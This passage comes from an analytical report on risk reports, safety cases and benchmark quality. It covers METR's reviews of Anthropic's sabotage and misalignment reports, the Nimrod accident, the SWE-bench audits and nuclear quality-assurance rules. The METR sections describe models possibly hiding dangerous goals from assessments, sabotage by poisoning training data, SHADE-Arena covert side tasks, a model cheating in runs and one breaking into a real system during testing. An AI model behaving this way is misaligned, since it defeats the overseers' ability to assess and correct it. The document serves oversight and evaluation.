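A report may pass all six checks and still be less certain than its separate claims suggest. Suppose a conclusion depends on five claims, all of them necessary, and the developer is 95% confident in each. Each has a 5% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of those chances, so

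confidence in all five ≥ 1 − (5 × 0.05) = 0.75

With 95% confidence in each of five claims, the guaranteed confidence that all five are true is therefore 75%. This is the worst case, in which no two claims are ever false together. If the claims are independent, the figure is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If they are all true or all false together, it is 95%. With ten claims, the guaranteed figure is 50%, and with twenty it is zero. To guarantee 95% for five claims, the developer needs 99% confidence in each.

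This is confidence that the whole argument is sound. The conclusion may still be true if one of the claims is false, and outside evidence can support it, as when METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research. But a developer that has only its own argument can't claim more confidence in the conclusion than the argument supports.

Safeguards catch more between them when one can fail without the others failing. Suppose automatic monitoring misses 20% of sabotage attempts and human code review also misses 20%. If their misses are independent, only 4% of attempts get past both. If they miss the same attempts, 20% do.

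METR found a dependence of this sort in Anthropic's sabotage report. The company described eight ways in which a model could cause a catastrophe through sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of later models. METR considered the company's arguments about three of them weaker because all three relied on the same alignment assessment, which METR thought was not sensitive enough. A reader who treated the eight arguments as independent would have counted that assessment more than once. Reviewers should therefore mark every piece of evidence that appears more than once in the tree.

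### METR's reviews of the February documents

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. That month, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report for practice, with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

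METR's March 2026 review covers the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. METR read a version with five passages missing from the public one, and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. It then assessed the reasoning behind each main claim and, separately, said whether it agreed with the claim. Four of the claims were about dangerous goals, meaning misaligned goals that the model would pursue consistently.

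| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Significant issues | Mostly agree |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of them | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Agree |

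The second claim is worth little without the third. Suppose 10% of models like this one had dangerous goals, and the assessment found nothing in 95% of the harmless models. If it missed 60% of the dangerous ones, a clean result would lower the chance that this model has dangerous goals only from 10% to about 6.6%. If it missed 5% of them, the chance would fall to about 0.6%, though "we found no evidence" would be equally true in both cases.

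METR doubted the assessment's sensitivity mainly because it expected the model to recognise that many of the scenarios were artificial, and because it knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. For instance, while measuring time horizons, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, although it had used different infrastructure and detection procedures for the two models.

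Anthropic published high scores for Opus 4.6 on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In a private answer to METR, it said that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about the report, because it concluded that other experiments in the report might also have problems that nobody had caught. That inference is reasonable, since the same people and procedures produced those experiments, though a single error is weak evidence of how common such errors are.

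METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. In its summary, METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. By then an early version of the model had broken into a real organisation's system in the January test, but Anthropic did not discover this until August, so the record that reassured METR was incomplete. METR's statement was still correct, because the break-in happened during testing, not public use, and the model had been told that it was in a simulation.

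Anthropic revised the sabotage report after reading METR's draft review. In its second review, of the 3 March version, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One significant issue was that Anthropic had traced misalignment mainly to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, although earlier stages could also cause it. The other was that Anthropic had not clearly stated which abilities a model would need for sabotage, so nobody could test whether Opus 4.6 had them. METR published both reviews, so readers can see which objections Anthropic answered. It recommended the first review because that one assessed the report as METR had originally received it.

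The two companion reviews of the section on automated research follow the same pattern. METR removed two issues from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to disclose the unanswered question and add the word "modest". It kept its objection that the survey could not distinguish a 0% chance from one just below 50%. Rewording could not fix that problem because Anthropic had already collected the answers.

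METR also doubted that staff could judge the question well, however Anthropic phrased it. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical when people who had spent little time with a model estimated the most it could do. METR therefore asked Anthropic to describe what access the participants had and for how long, and to survey more people.

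### METR's reviews of the August report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. SiliconANGLE reports that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out a less prominent revision: Anthropic changed a past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. A safety case can therefore turn out to be wrong without any new model or test, when someone finds that a safeguard was not working as described.

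METR reviewed the section on misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

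METR read an internal version of Anthropic's report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public report would therefore probably overestimate the monitoring, and could not check by how much. When a developer withholds material, reviewers can at least state which way it changes their conclusions, as METR did here.

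Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Reviewers who have only a report can compare its wording with its evidence and test its inferences, but they cannot recompute results from logs or look for experiments the report doesn't mention. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. METR made only minor changes that did not affect the review's conclusions.

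The October agreement is also temporary, because limited capability is a reason for confidence only until the models improve. METR published a second review in November, after Anthropic had given it much more internal data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

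According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic wrote in August that automated research might become a concern once progress was twice as fast as before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic said this had not happened yet, but that it was less confident of this than before. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval includes 2, so the estimate cannot settle whether the pace had doubled. The estimate also includes data from after July, so it does not directly test Anthropic's August statement. Part of the acceleration may also have had causes other than AI.

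Outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence that persuaded METR. The same post quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's redactions to a report of about 100 pages removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied publicly that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much, and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

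### The Nimrod safety case

METR found weak arguments for conclusions it still thought were true. A British military aircraft, by contrast, had a weak safety case with a false conclusion, and 14 people died.

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan. Leaking fuel had met an exposed hot pipe, as Haddon-Cave (2017) explained in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The aircraft had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up with a Ministry of Defence project team, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

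The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It had taken four years to produce, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. Haddon-Cave judged it virtually worthless as a safety tool and concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

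Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the main criticisms of BAE Systems. The company had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire hazard around the hot duct, had both labels, and nobody had assessed it properly. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems still gave the others the impression that it had completed the work and they could sign it off.

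A reviewer could have found this by counting the hazards marked "Open", without understanding aircraft fuel systems. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts that the ministry accepted the work with little challenge. Haddon-Cave regretted that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ had asked "some intelligent questions". The list of signatories included an independent adviser, but this did not ensure that anyone independent examined the analysis.

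Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his finding that the safety case consequently became a "tick-box" exercise. A long record is evidence of safety, but by the same 3/n limit that applies to a clean sample of test items, 30 years without a particular kind of accident are still compatible with one every ten years.

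METR used the same kind of evidence when it relied partly on the absence of incidents and of reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research. It had a better justification in one respect, because millions of people can try a public model in a few months and would probably notice a common, visible ability. They might not notice sabotage that a model concealed or carried out only in rare circumstances. A clean record is therefore stronger evidence against automated research than against hidden misalignment.

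### Confirmation bias and how to counter it

People who write a safety case know from the start what it is supposed to conclude. Critics of the method argue that this invites *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs and to interpret doubtful evidence in their favour. An engineer asked to show that an aircraft is safe will stop looking when the case seems complete, at a point where one asked to find out how it could crash would carry on.

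Anthropic's survey shows how evidence can be biased towards an expected answer without dishonesty. The survey's title referred to "ASL 4", a level in the company's safety policy, and Anthropic told staff in the first line that it would use the survey as a main input for ruling that level out or in. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Only the people who gave alarming answers then received follow-up messages. METR rated the framing as a minor issue, and each step has an innocent explanation, but each would tend to push the count towards the answer Anthropic expected.

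Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases". The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected this one, according to the military aviation regulator set up after the review (UK MAA, 2014). A new name would probably have achieved little on its own, since Anthropic already calls its documents risk reports and its survey still had these faults.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that people would hold the same assumptions without a safety case, and that those assumptions would be harder to correct. Anthropic had written down and numbered its claims, so METR could dispute individual sentences and Anthropic could change them. The bias is a reason to include critics in the process rather than to abandon written arguments.

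One way to check a risk report or safety case is to have a reviewer use the same evidence to write the strongest case that the model is dangerous. The reviewer then has to find the report's weakest claim and describe what would happen if it were false, whereas a reviewer asked only whether the report is reasonable can easily say yes. If the opposing case is unconvincing, that is better evidence for the report than general approval would be. Anthropic has both internal stress-testing reviews and external reviews by METR.

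The opposing reviewers need time, access to the logs and somebody who has to answer them. Otherwise they may just add another sign-off, as QinetiQ did. It also matters who the reviewers are. The August report includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. A model may be good at finding arithmetic errors and missing steps in such a document, but its review cannot count as independent evidence that it has no hidden goals, because its reassurance would be worthless if it had them.

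Another response is to record doubts explicitly. Safety engineers list specific reasons why a claim might be false, called *defeaters*, next to the evidence. In its reviews, METR similarly rates the severity of each objection and identifies those that Anthropic resolved in private correspondence, so readers can see that an objection existed even when they cannot see what answered it.

A list of doubts does not help if nothing depends on it. The Nimrod's hazard list was such a list, and it included H73, marked "Open". Each doubt therefore needs a consequence that applies until someone resolves the doubt. For Anthropic's survey, part of the list might look like this.

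| Doubt | What would resolve it | Until then |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" could mean a 45% chance | Ask each person for a percentage | Write "less likely than not", not "very low" |
| Staff may misjudge what the model can do | Give it real research tasks and grade the results | Treat the survey as supporting evidence only |
| AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it | Measure the pace of progress directly | Limit the claim to full automation |
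| Some reassuring answers may be misreadings | Follow up with a random sample of them | Publish the first count beside the final one |

The person who wrote the claim should not decide whether a doubt about it has been resolved. If the doubt is unresolved on the release date, the developer can still publish, but with the weaker wording in the last column.

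## Preventing defects early compared with correcting them late

An evaluator can run all the checks described so far and still learn a year later that part of the test was faulty. By then, other people have quoted the scores and made decisions based on them. The best-documented example is SWE-bench, a test of programming ability. Since 2024, OpenAI has reported serious faults in SWE-bench or one of its successors three times.

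OpenAI used SWE-bench as a safety test under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, although the benchmark is not a safety test in itself. The scores helped OpenAI judge how well its models could act on their own.

### Three rounds of correction

Each SWE-bench task comes from a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the repair, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests used to check it. The fix must pass tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own repair, as well as older tests that check whether anything else has broken.

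Some of these tests were unfair. In one task, the report described a library that ignored one of its settings. To pass, a fix had to display a warning in the exact words the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model had no access to.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the first correction. The company worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers reviewed each task separately, and OpenAI removed it if even one reported a serious problem. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original test and 33.2% on the new one. The new set contained fewer long tasks, but this explains only part of the increase, because scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

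The next correction came in February 2026, in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It chose the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. Most of the faulty tasks had tests that required a particular implementation. One required a function called "get_annotation", which the instructions never mentioned. Other faulty tasks had tests for things the instructions did not request, such as repairs to three problems when the model had been told about only one.

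OpenAI also found that models from three companies could recite parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

Scale AI built several early checks into SWE-Bench Pro. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that people set up the environments, rewrote the problem descriptions and verified that the tests were relevant and gave consistent results. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes every task as human-verified. OpenAI's February post mentions checking whether models had memorised SWE-Bench Pro, but doesn't mention checking whether its tests were sound.

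A warning appeared the next day in the blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Many had tests that barely checked the required function. One test required a wrong answer because the project's programmers had made "is not one of" work like "is one of", and the benchmark used their tests from before they noticed the mistake. A commenter later audited the whole set, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable and told the maintainers, but got no reply.

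### How OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI published its own audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286.

AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4%). Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before seeing the filter's analysis, and judged 249 tasks broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between these figures.

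The engineers' labels overlapped with the agents' in 74% of the tasks that the agents had put in a fault category. The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little, which let incomplete fixes pass. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark, but the agents' for only 4.1%.

Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed. If 5% of those tasks were also broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to 37%. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged tasks would have shown whether this was a problem.

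OpenAI retracted its recommendation after five months (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). A much smaller audit in February could have prevented the recommendation. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a random sample of 20 would have contained six broken tasks on average, and the chance of drawing no broken tasks would have been less than one in a thousand.

### Why 59.4% is not the benchmark's error rate

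OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, chosen because o3 had trouble with them, and found that at least 59.4% were flawed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported in February that this percentage applied to the whole benchmark. It applies only to the audited tasks, because faulty tasks are much more common among those a model fails than among those it solves.

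The engineers found about 82 faulty tasks (59.4% of 138), or 16.4% of all 500. That is a minimum, because the audit did not cover the other 362. Tasks that o3 solved every time are unlikely to have impossible tests, but they may have tests that are too easy. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found insufficient tests in 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified, or 26 tasks. An audit of failures would probably miss most of these.

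The July figure of about 30% is a share of the whole public set, so it is not comparable with 59.4%. Dividing the 249 broken tasks by the 286 that OpenAI had flagged would have given 87%.

Given the 16.4% figure, the 2024 review also looks better than the history suggests. It rejected about 1,160 of the 1,699 tasks and passed 539. If 16.4% of the 539 were faulty, the reviewers missed about 88. OpenAI admits that it probably removed some good tasks, but even if half of the 1,160 were good, the reviewers would have caught 580 of 668 faulty tasks, or 87%. About one in six of the tasks that passed would still be faulty because so many were faulty to begin with.

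A model can still pass some faulty tasks. OpenAI described them as "extremely difficult or impossible", and if they were all impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. But a comment on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* gives Claude Mythos's score as 93.9%. A model with that score fails only about 30 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the instructions omitted, along with the software version that might have introduced it.

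### What late correction cannot undo

AI developers had used SWE-bench Verified in safety assessments before OpenAI found these faults. OpenAI's system card for o1 lists a score of 40.9% among its tests of autonomy. If o1 had passed none of the 82 faulty tasks, it would have scored about 49% on the rest, so the published figure may have made the model look less capable than it was. OpenAI used several tests of autonomy, so a higher score might not have changed its decision, but it can no longer make that decision with the correct score. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* also lists a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified among the tests of whether the model could do AI research.

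The replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, also spread before anyone had audited it thoroughly. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, moved its public dashboard to the benchmark partly to "ground AI safety discussions", according to the center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

Comparisons with older models are also hard to repair. When a task's instructions change, every model has to attempt it again, and some are no longer available. A chart of progress then has a break, with old models on one version of the benchmark and new models on another. Even scores on benchmarks with the same name may not be comparable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the organisation uses only 484 of the 500 tasks, those it has validated on its own computers.

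Outsiders could recalculate some old scores if they knew which tasks were faulty. OpenAI published its reviewers' labels for every task in 2024, but Ganhotra notes that it did not do so after either of the 2026 audits. Wang and colleagues published their labels and found that removing the tasks their auditor flagged raised the average score on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed the ranking of models.

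Old scores also remain in circulation. Ganhotra reports that Anthropic still published SWE-bench Verified results when it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and noted in a footnote that its checks had flagged possible memorisation. A company that chose a programming tool from a sales presentation in 2025 has little reason to look for corrections and may never see them.

### What early checking cannot find

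In August 2024, GPT-4o failed about 334 of the 500 tasks. Even if those included all 82 faulty tasks, about three-quarters of its failures were on tasks with no known fault, so a reviewer examining them would mostly have found the model's own errors. A model that scores 80.9% fails only about 96 tasks, and if it failed all 82 faulty ones, they would make up 86% of its failures. The actual share was lower because real models passed some of the faulty tasks, but as models improve, faults in the test account for a larger share of their failures.

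In the intervening period, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reported an audit of the benchmark. Of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems could solve, Brand and Denain inspected 40 and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5–10% of the whole benchmark was flawed, well below the later minimum of 16.4%. Their estimate for tasks that at least one system had solved was mostly extrapolation, whereas OpenAI's audit also included tasks that o3 solved only some of the time.

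Nobody can fully anticipate the unusual solutions, correct or incomplete, that stronger models will submit, or what those models will have memorised. OpenAI warned in 2024 that models had probably seen the public code in training, but it could not test models that did not yet exist. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

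But many of the faults were visible from the start. Anyone who compared the instructions with the tests could have noticed that "get_annotation" appeared only in the tests. The 2024 reviewers were asked to look for this kind of mismatch, but they either missed it or considered it minor. Wang and colleagues' AI auditor later flagged both that task and the one with the three repairs, without seeing OpenAI's post. No model could have done this as well in 2024, but evaluators can now use such tools before they publish.

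Early checks therefore need to be followed by planned later ones. An evaluator could recheck every failed task, and a random sample of passed ones, each time the best score rises by ten percentage points. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, that rule would have required five audits before the one OpenAI did.

### The claim that late defects cost far more to fix

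Software engineers commonly argue for early checking on the grounds that a defect costs many times more to fix if it is found late. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) puts this claim first, stating that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than doing so during the requirements and design phase. People tend to quote that figure, but the paper adds that the ratio is more like 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems.

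The software engineer Barry Boehm first reported in 1976 that defects cost more to fix the later they are found. His 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* charted this effect with data from large projects at companies such as IBM and TRW. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) found that nearly every later citation led back to this book or related works. One table it examined listed nine sources, but only Boehm's book contained data from real projects, and several of the others were made-up examples.

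TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) had already quoted Laurent Bossavit, who investigates software folklore, as saying that the evidence for Boehm's curve "just isn't up to any reasonable standard". One of the studies behind the curve had found a 2-to-1 ratio in the opposite direction. Another popular version of the claim cites the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". According to Slashdot, Bossavit traced this version to course notes from an internal training programme and found no data behind them.

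Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, with about 47,000 recorded defects. Programmers had noted the phase in which each defect arose and the phase in which they removed it. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it found, so the figures include time spent looking for defects.

| Where the defect arose | Median time if found in the first review | Median time if found in the last phase with enough data |
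|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 24 minutes (system test) |
| Design | 11 minutes | 14 minutes (acceptance test) |
| Code | 10 minutes | 16 minutes (acceptance test) |

The only statistically significant increase was for planning defects, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in the first tests of the code. Even the slowest tenth of fixes did not come close to a hundredfold increase. For requirements defects, those fixes took at least 42 minutes early and at least 126 minutes late.

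The study's data stop before delivery, whereas Boehm and Basili's ratio concerns defects found afterwards. Menzies and colleagues reply that older studies had reported 40-fold and 100-fold increases before delivery, and that they found none in their own data. That is a good argument against a universal law, but it doesn't cover defects found once customers have the software. All 171 projects also used the same disciplined development method, created by the employer of two of the researchers, and most were small, with a median length of about two months. Fix times varied so much that the study could have missed a real doubling.

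The SWE-bench audits allow a rough comparison of the effort needed to find faulty tasks.

| Audit | Human reviews | Tasks judged faulty | Reviews per faulty task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, before release | 5,097 | about 1,160 | 4.4 |
| February 2026 | at least 828 | about 82 | at least 10 |
| July 2026 | 1,430 | 249 | 5.7 |

The comparison is crude, because the reviews differed in length, the 2024 count includes false alarms, and OpenAI's software had already narrowed the search in July. Still, finding late faults took at most a few times as many reviews as finding early ones.

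Early checking is worthwhile even if defects do not get harder to fix over time. Removing an unfair test takes a few minutes whenever someone does it, but the longer the test stays in place, the more people will have relied on the score. Somebody then has to find those people, rerun models and reconsider decisions. If a developer has already released a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it cannot take them back.

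Fixing a test before any model has taken it is easier to defend, because nobody knows which model's score the fix will raise. Late correction also depends on someone finding the fault. Thousands of people use SWE-bench, and a blogger could audit it in public. A private test of dangerous capabilities may have only a few users, so a fault missed in the first review could remain for years.

### When each approach is cheaper

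Suppose an evaluator has a test of 500 tasks and an expert's time costs $100 an hour. Three experts each spend half an hour reviewing every task, which takes 750 hours and costs $75,000. Suppose also that this review lowers the chance of someone finding serious faults after publication from 80% to 40%. In line with Menzies and colleagues' results, assume that repairing a task costs the same at any time, so the repair cost does not affect the comparison.

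A late correction costs $75,000 for a full review, $5,000 to rerun each model, and $1,000 to trace and correct each published claim. If the test informs a release decision, there is also a 5% chance that the faults led to a wrong decision costing $10 million, which adds $500,000 on average. Early review lowers the chance of a late correction by 40 percentage points, so on average it saves 40% of the cost of that correction.

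| Use of the test | Models | Claims | Cost of a late correction | Average saving from early review | Cheaper approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing internal versions | 2 | 5 | $90,000 | $36,000 | Correct late |
| Public benchmark | 40 | 100 | $375,000 | $150,000 | Review early |
| Release decision | 2 | 5 | $590,000 | $236,000 | Review early |

Early review costs $75,000 and is worthwhile if it saves more than that. Under these assumptions, it does so when a late correction would cost more than $75,000 / 0.4, or $187,500.

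The result depends heavily on how well early review works. If review lowered the chance of a late correction only from 80% to 70%, the break-even point would rise to $750,000, and correcting late would be cheaper in all three cases. This could happen if most faults appeared only when stronger models were tested.

An AI audit of 500 tasks costs $300 at the $0.60 per task reported for Auto Benchmark Audit. If an expert then spends 40 hours checking its findings, the total is $4,300. Even if the combined check lowered the chance of a late correction by only 10 percentage points, it would be worthwhile whenever that correction would cost more than $43,000, as it would for the internal test. An evaluator with little money should therefore start with an AI audit, and pay for full expert review when many people will use the test or a serious decision depends on it.

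The calculation in the table favours late correction in one respect, because it leaves out faults that nobody finds. An undetected fault could lead to a worse decision than any of the faults counted.

### A correction procedure

When someone confirms a serious fault, the evaluator should publish a notice wherever the test and its scores appear, without waiting for the repair. The notice should include the affected tasks and versions, whether the fault raises or lowers scores, and what people should do until it is fixed. If the tasks are secret, the evaluator can give the number of affected tasks and send the details to the people who rely on the results. The notice should also name a person who will answer reports of further faults, since a commenter who audited SWE-Bench Pro never heard back.

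The evaluator then makes a new version with its own number and list of changes, and keeps the old one so that others can reproduce the old scores. Someone else should test the repairs, because repairs can create new faults, as Li, Fan and Zhuang discovered when they fixed their audit code.

*Rescoring* should cover every model whose results the evaluator still publishes, not only the newest or the one whose developer complained. Saved outputs are enough if only the grading or the statistics changed, as when METR recalculated its time horizons in March 2026. If a task changed and a model is no longer available to repeat it, the model keeps its old score, labelled as such. Ganhotra suggests publishing a second score on the cleaner part of a benchmark, which also works as a temporary measure during repairs. When the original records are too poor to trust, people may have to redo the work entirely,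 as the US Department of Energy did with some of its modelling for the proposed Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site.

The evaluator next compiles a *list of affected claims* by following the traceability table in reverse, from the faulty task to every sentence and decision that used its score. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to models that score 60%, and a correction raises one model from 55% to 64%. The developer has to reopen that decision at once, whereas a change from 20% to 23% requires only a corrected number. If nobody can calculate the new score, the evaluator should mark the claim "unknown" rather than leave it blank. The person who made the original decision should sign the entry to confirm that they received the correction.

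The last step is to find the *root cause*, meaning both why the fault arose and why earlier checks missed it. OpenAI's July post convincingly explains how the faults arose in both benchmarks. The benchmarks' tests came from real software projects, where programmers write tests to check one particular change and can settle unclear points by talking to each other. Such tests were never meant to recognise every correct solution. SWE-Bench Pro's tasks also came from such projects, so in February this explanation would have been a reason to audit its tests before recommending it. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

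## How nuclear and drug licensing make quality assurance a legal duty

OpenAI chose when to audit SWE-Bench Pro and what to publish. A company that wants to run a nuclear power station or sell a new medicine has much less choice, because the law sets standards for how it must check and record the evidence in its licence application.

### What changes when a regulator can refuse

The public had already been using the model for months when METR criticised the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. A licensing regulator judges the evidence before the activity starts, and can refuse a licence even if it suspects the applicant's conclusion is right.

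The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had this power over a proposed nuclear waste repository under Yucca Mountain, in Nevada. The applicant was another federal agency, the Department of Energy (DOE). *Yucca Mountain* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, describes the planned review. NRC staff would take up to 180 days to check that the application was complete, and could reject it or demand missing documents. They would then spend 18 to 24 months examining the data, models and design. A panel of judges would hold public hearings on disputed points, and the commissioners would review the panel's decision. The NRC could authorise construction, attach conditions or refuse.

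DOE also had to put every potentially relevant document into a shared electronic database at least six months before it applied. The state of Nevada, which opposed the repository, could search millions of documents for mistakes and raise any it found at the hearings. DOE therefore had to prepare for an opponent to check its working files as well as its final report.

### The nuclear rules on data, code and documents

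The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*, usually called Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, requires every applicant for a construction permit to describe its quality assurance programme in its safety report. An NRC presentation lists 18 criteria that the programme must meet, including organisation and design control.

The Yucca Mountain repository has its own quality assurance rules in 10 CFR Part 63. They cover scientific studies and the collection and analysis of data as well as construction, so they are a closer parallel to AI testing than rules about pumps and welds.

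Under Part 63, someone other than the original designers has to check each design. The rule covers analyses of heat and water flow as well as engineering drawings. The checkers can review the design, repeat the calculation by another method or run tests. They may work for the same organisation as the designers, but quality assurance staff must report to managers senior enough to give them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" when these conflict with safety.

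Authorised staff must approve every procedure, and any change to it, before release. Inspection and test records must identify who recorded the data, the result, whether it was acceptable, and what was done about any deficiency. Staff must correct defects promptly. If a defect is significant, they must also establish its cause, act to prevent a recurrence, and report the defect, its cause and the action taken to management. A nuclear applicant that skips these steps violates regulations, whereas a careful AI evaluator might take them voluntarily after a correction. The controls are stricter for the parts of the repository that matter most to safety.

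Part 63 requires the applicant to write and follow procedures for any work that affects quality. It does not mention software by name, but DOE's procedures required staff to test the software behind the safety analysis or develop it in a way that made it reliable, according to GAO's *Yucca Mountain* (2006). A scientist could therefore violate the rules by failing to document a program's installation or testing, even if the program gave the right answer.

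A separate NRC rule, *Completeness and accuracy of information* (10 CFR 50.9), requires the information applicants submit to the regulator, and the records the law obliges them to keep, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The NRC applies the same duty to Yucca Mountain in 10 CFR 63.10. An error like Anthropic's, which counted a missing survey answer as a reassuring one, would violate such a rule if it were material to the regulator's decision.

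According to the Code of Federal Regulations, applicants must also notify the NRC within two working days of identifying information with significant implications for public health and safety. They violate this part of the rule only if they recognised that the information was significant and did not report it. A company that overlooks a warning sign has not broken it, although it may still have submitted inaccurate information.

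### Good Laboratory Practice

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. Before anyone tries the medicine on people, laboratories test it on animals for harmful effects, and the company submits the laboratories' reports to the FDA. Until the 1970s, the FDA generally trusted these reports without examining the raw records.

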